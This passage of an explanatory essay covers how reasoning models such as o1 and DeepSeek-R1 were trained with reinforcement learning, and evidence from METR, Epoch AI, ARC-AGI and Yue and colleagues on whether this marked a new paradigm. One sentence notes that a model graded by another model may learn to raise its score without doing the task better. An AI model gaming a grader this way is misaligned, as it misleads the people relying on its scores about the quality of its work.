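2. A program checked the answers, by comparing them with the known result or by running the model's code against tests.
3. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting the working in the required place. Nobody scored the working itself.
4. Training adjusted the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

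The direction and strength of the adjustment depend on a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the reward for layout. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each correct attempt counts for more than each wrong one because correct attempts are rarer. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

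Guo and colleagues trained the model for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning also grew longer, up to thousands of tokens, although the training didn't reward length. The model began to check its results and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started writing "wait" much more often.

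This version, called R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The researchers added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more training on ordinary text tasks, and further reinforcement learning to make the released model, DeepSeek-R1. It scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, so most of the mathematical skill had come without human examples of how to reason.

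### Why extra computation helps twice

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. With extra training, the model makes more attempts and so has more chances to find an approach that works and learn to use it consistently.

Extra time helps because, as Kokotajlo explained in 2021, each pass through the network can build on notes from earlier ones. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of working gets 5,000 passes, so it can store a partial result, detect a mistake and start again. When Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of an attempt late in DeepSeek's training, both the length of the working and the accuracy jumped.

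OpenAI also tried taking the most common answer from 64 attempts:

| Model | AIME, one attempt | AIME, most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an ordinary language model | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

(Elsewhere in the same announcement, OpenAI gives 12 percent for GPT-4o.) GPT-4o still did far worse with 64 attempts than o1 did with one. Inference compute helps a model much more if the model has been trained to use it, so training and inference compute work best together.

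The method needs answers that a program can check. Guo and colleagues say it is hard to build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing. If another model grades the answers, the model in training may learn to raise its score without doing the task better. R1-Zero scored 24.7 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to general requests, while the released DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained on human preferences, scored 87.6 percent. OpenAI also found that people did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

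### The case for a new paradigm

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what somebody wrote. Reinforcement learning rewards it for getting the right answer by any method, so in principle the model can learn methods that nobody has written down. Guo and colleagues at first left out human demonstrations because they thought imitation could keep a model from finding better ways to reason.

The pace of progress also seems to have changed. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, about two hours for OpenAI's o3, and more than five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

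| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6× |
| from 2023 | 131 days | about 7× |
| from 2024 | 89 days | about 17× |

The last rate is much less certain than it looks. METR had just changed its set of tasks, and with the old set the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The change alone lowered the horizon of that version of GPT-4 by 35 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. People had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In March 2026, a correction by METR lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Progress probably sped up, but the size of the increase is unknown.

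Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar change in a different measure. The best models improved by about 8 points a year on Epoch's capability index before April 2024 and by about 15 afterward. April 2024 was five months before OpenAI released o1, so something else may have contributed, or the estimated date may be a little early. Epoch AI's later study found no acceleration in one of its four measures, which gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. Companies increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and written reasoning at about the same time, so the trends can't show which of them mattered most.

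### ARC-AGI and Chollet's reading of it

The most striking evidence for the new-paradigm view comes from ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that François Chollet designed in 2019 so that memorized knowledge would help very little. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper about the test's successor, describes the original as a measure of fluid intelligence, the kind people use on unfamiliar problems.

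These are some scores on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | not given |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | not given |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts (December 2024) | 75.7% | about $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts (December 2024) | 87.5% | about $4,560 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 98% | $0.52 |

Models grew enormously between 2020 and early 2024, but their score on the ARC-AGI test hardly moved. It then rose by 70 points in a single year. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, Chollet wrote that training bigger versions of the same design on more data "is not enough" and that "Further progress is about new ideas."

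Chollet thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves one and the model runs it, which works well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. In his view, o3 could also combine these programs into a new one while it worked. He guessed that it did so by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, using another model to rate how promising each one looked.

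The scores strongly support his claim against strict scaling but are weaker evidence for his explanation. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the test's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Using about 172 times as much computation also raised the score by 12 points, so part of the success came from using more computation on each puzzle.

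Chollet admitted that he could only speculate about how o3 worked. He believed that such systems depended on reasoning written and labeled by people, but a month later DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any such data. R1-Zero hadn't learned to reason from nothing, since its pretraining text included a lot of worked mathematics and some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. Chollet also wrote that o3 proved "architecture is everything", but DeepSeek got its result without changing the architecture of its base model.

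Chollet's organization had already prepared a harder test, ARC-AGI-2. He expected that o3 might score under 30 percent on it even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would get more than 95 percent without practice. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, a system from the company Poetiq soon beat the human average. Chollet saw the progress as support for his view that intelligence means adapting to new situations rather than storing knowledge. He still considered solving these puzzles a necessary step toward AGI but not AGI itself, because the models continued to fail basic tasks.

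### Does reinforcement learning add anything to the pretrained model?

People who see reasoning models as a continuation of scaling first point out that the network is still a transformer and that training still changes its parameters by small amounts.

Reinforcement learning also depends heavily on pretraining, which has to make good attempts fairly common before reinforcement learning can select them. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will include a success only 1.6 percent of the time, and without a success there is nothing to reward. If it has a 15 percent chance, 16 attempts will include a success 93 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues similarly credit the pretrained model with substantial potential for complex reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* describes a fixed set of pretraining data as the foundation of o1.

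In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a pretrained model anything it couldn't already do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems and kept another 821 for testing. They then gave the original and trained versions up to 256 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

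| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | Test problems, 1 try | Test problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reinforcement learning, the model did far better than before when it had one try at each problem, but it solved slightly fewer problems when it had 256 tries. The training had therefore made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. Given repeated attempts at 30 AIME problems, the same model solved 23 before the training and 19 after it, and all 19 were among the 23.

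Because a model with hundreds of tries can guess the answer to a mathematics problem, Yue and colleagues read the base model's working for the hardest problems in one easier set. The model had answered 25 of them correctly, and for 24 of those it had produced at least one correct line of reasoning. They also found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

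In the table, accuracy with one try rose by another 16 points on the training problems after the first 150 steps of reinforcement learning, but by only 3 on the test problems. Most of the later improvement apparently did not carry over to new problems of the same kind, which is another reason for caution about the method.

But this experiment was small. Over 450 steps the model wrote about 460,000 attempts, while DeepSeek's much larger model wrote more than 5 million, each of which could be at least four times as long. Longer training may take a model further from its starting abilities. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and reported solutions beyond the original model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues in its title,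 which claims that a planned sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the largest models, a model that answers correctly on the first try is useful in a way the base model isn't, because someone with a new problem usually can't pick the one correct answer out of 256. Their result traces the skill to pretraining, which makes pretraining a bigger part of the explanation for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 than the word "reasoning" suggests.

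### A scaling curve with a ceiling

If reinforcement learning follows predictable curves as computing power grows, it looks more like another stage of scaling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for such curves in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and kept 1,000 problems aside. Every 100 steps, the model tried each of those problems 16 times. The share of correct attempts followed an S-shaped curve:

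gain so far = total possible gain / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

C is the computing power used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B equal to 2, which is close to what they found for their best method, the model gets half the possible gain when C equals M, 80 percent when C is twice M, 94 percent at four times M and 99 percent at ten times M.

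In their largest experiment, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. As in pretraining, a developer can therefore use the early part of a training run to judge whether the rest is worth paying for.

These gains level off, though, whereas pretraining error keeps falling slowly over a huge range of computing power. The best method reached a predicted ceiling of about 61 percent on held-out problems, and more training with the same model and data would not get it past that.

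Developers can raise the ceiling by making other changes. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but brought it to a higher final level. A larger model, a mixture of experts, also outperformed the small one while using a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning.

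This is good evidence only for a loose kind of continuity. Khatri and colleagues built their method from techniques that others had already published, and some techniques that looked best in short experiments fell behind in longer ones. So more computing power helped most when people also improved the method, which is how broad scaling is supposed to work.

Reinforcement learning's small initial budgets may explain why progress was so fast at first. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75 percent as much computing power as its pretraining. DeepSeek could have increased it almost 27-fold before it matched pretraining. OpenAI increased it more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A company can do this a few times, but after that reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. *METR time horizons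 now 10x/year* makes this argument and predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

### How the label changes the scores

The three premises give different answers about reasoning models:

| Premise | Do reasoning models support it? | Effect on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scaling | no, because the training objective changed | Branwen loses part of the credit for progress in 2024 and 2025 |
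| Broad scaling | yes, because developers added a training stage to the same kind of network | Cotra and Kokotajlo gain, since both expected reinforcement learning on top of pretraining |
| New-paradigm premise | only if learning from rewards counts as a new principle | Yudkowsky gains some credit for expecting a new idea |

Reasoning models do not meet the definition of strict scaling. They use more computing power, but the GPT-4o results show that giving more of it to an ordinary model was no substitute for the new training.

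Broad scaling is the better of the other two labels, though this choice is closer. Developers had been applying reinforcement learning to language models for years. Brown and colleagues named it as a promising next step when they introduced GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues used it to make InstructGPT. The main change in 2024 was that companies used much more of it, on problems whose answers a program could check. Still, imitating people and learning from success are different ways to learn, and someone could reasonably call the move from one to the other a change of principle.

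Calling reasoning models a new paradigm would do little to support the writers who had said one was needed. Hanson expected brain emulations, Hawkins wanted reference frames and Marcus wanted explicit models of the world, but o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were built on none of these. Marcus can point to the symbolic tools that later models use, but DeepSeek-R1 could not use even a calculator or a search engine. The people who came closest to describing reasoning models before 2022 were on the scaling side.

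Branwen was also less wrong than the table may suggest. He had expected size and varied experience to produce reasoning, and Yue and colleagues found a surprising amount of it in a model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. He was wrong to think that pretraining alone would make that reasoning reliable.

### The people who still wanted new ideas

Several leading researchers thought in 2025 that AGI would need more than this. They included people who had helped create the methods in use.

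Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in large networks, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He thought the models generalized much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practices 10,000 hours for programming contests and wins them, but has a less impressive career than a more broadly talented student who practiced for 100.

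The evidence for this worry is mixed. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the later gains hardly extended to new problems, and the measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress mostly cover mathematics and programming. But OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, an exam-style test, so its training helped outside the fields where answers are easiest to check. The improvement in many of those subjects may have been small, because GPT-4o already scored high.

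Sutton, whose essay had encouraged the scaling writers, criticized language models more strongly than Sutskever did. He objected that they learn what people would say instead of learning from the results of their own actions. In 2025, he and David Silver, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called for an "era of experience", in which AI systems would learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods. Yue and colleagues suggest a similar approach to overcome the limits they found.

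Reasoning models already learn from results, since a wrong answer gets no reward, and this partly answers Sutton's objection. But they learn this way only during training, on problems that people have chosen. The gap in cumulative learning that Russell named therefore remains, and it isn't obvious that more reinforcement learning of the kind used for o1 would close it.

LeCun, who left Meta around the end of 2025 to start his own company, wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves, partly from video, and use that knowledge to plan. Better mathematics scores are weak evidence about his objection, which concerns abilities such as predicting what will happen when a glass tips over. Whether a robot can do ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home would be a much better test.

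The AAAI survey, in which most researchers doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI, appeared two months after DeepSeek-R1, so it can't show what they thought once reasoning models had become common. At the end of that year, ARC Prize (2025) ranked AI reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models but added that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI".

These views are all consistent with the progress of 2020 to 2025. A person can accept that deep learning produced all of it and still believe that the rest of the way to AGI requires something else. It is hard to tell when such a belief has been proved wrong, because AI systems keep passing tests that people had thought would require a new idea.

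That happened again in 2026. In March, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to explore and work out the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at launch scored about half a percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the version of the test that ARC Prize uses to compare companies.

On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 percent with different software around it. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the model in the standard set-up carries forward only the notes it writes, while the other set-up preserves its reasoning state and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The 37-point difference therefore came from how the system managed its memory, without a larger model or new training.

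This result weakens the claim that AI needs something other than language models to explore an unfamiliar situation. It doesn't show that size or reinforcement learning was the cause, and a critic could call the better memory a new idea. Scores on the leaderboard also typically level off as a model spends longer thinking, which is a reason not to expect too much from inference compute alone.

The expected slowdown in METR's trend is harder to check. By May 2026, the best models had reached time horizons of about 16 hours, and METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure longer ones. A slower trend would fit the argument about reinforcement-learning budgets, while several more years at the 2024 pace would suggest that developers had found another source of progress. METR will need longer tasks to tell which is happening.
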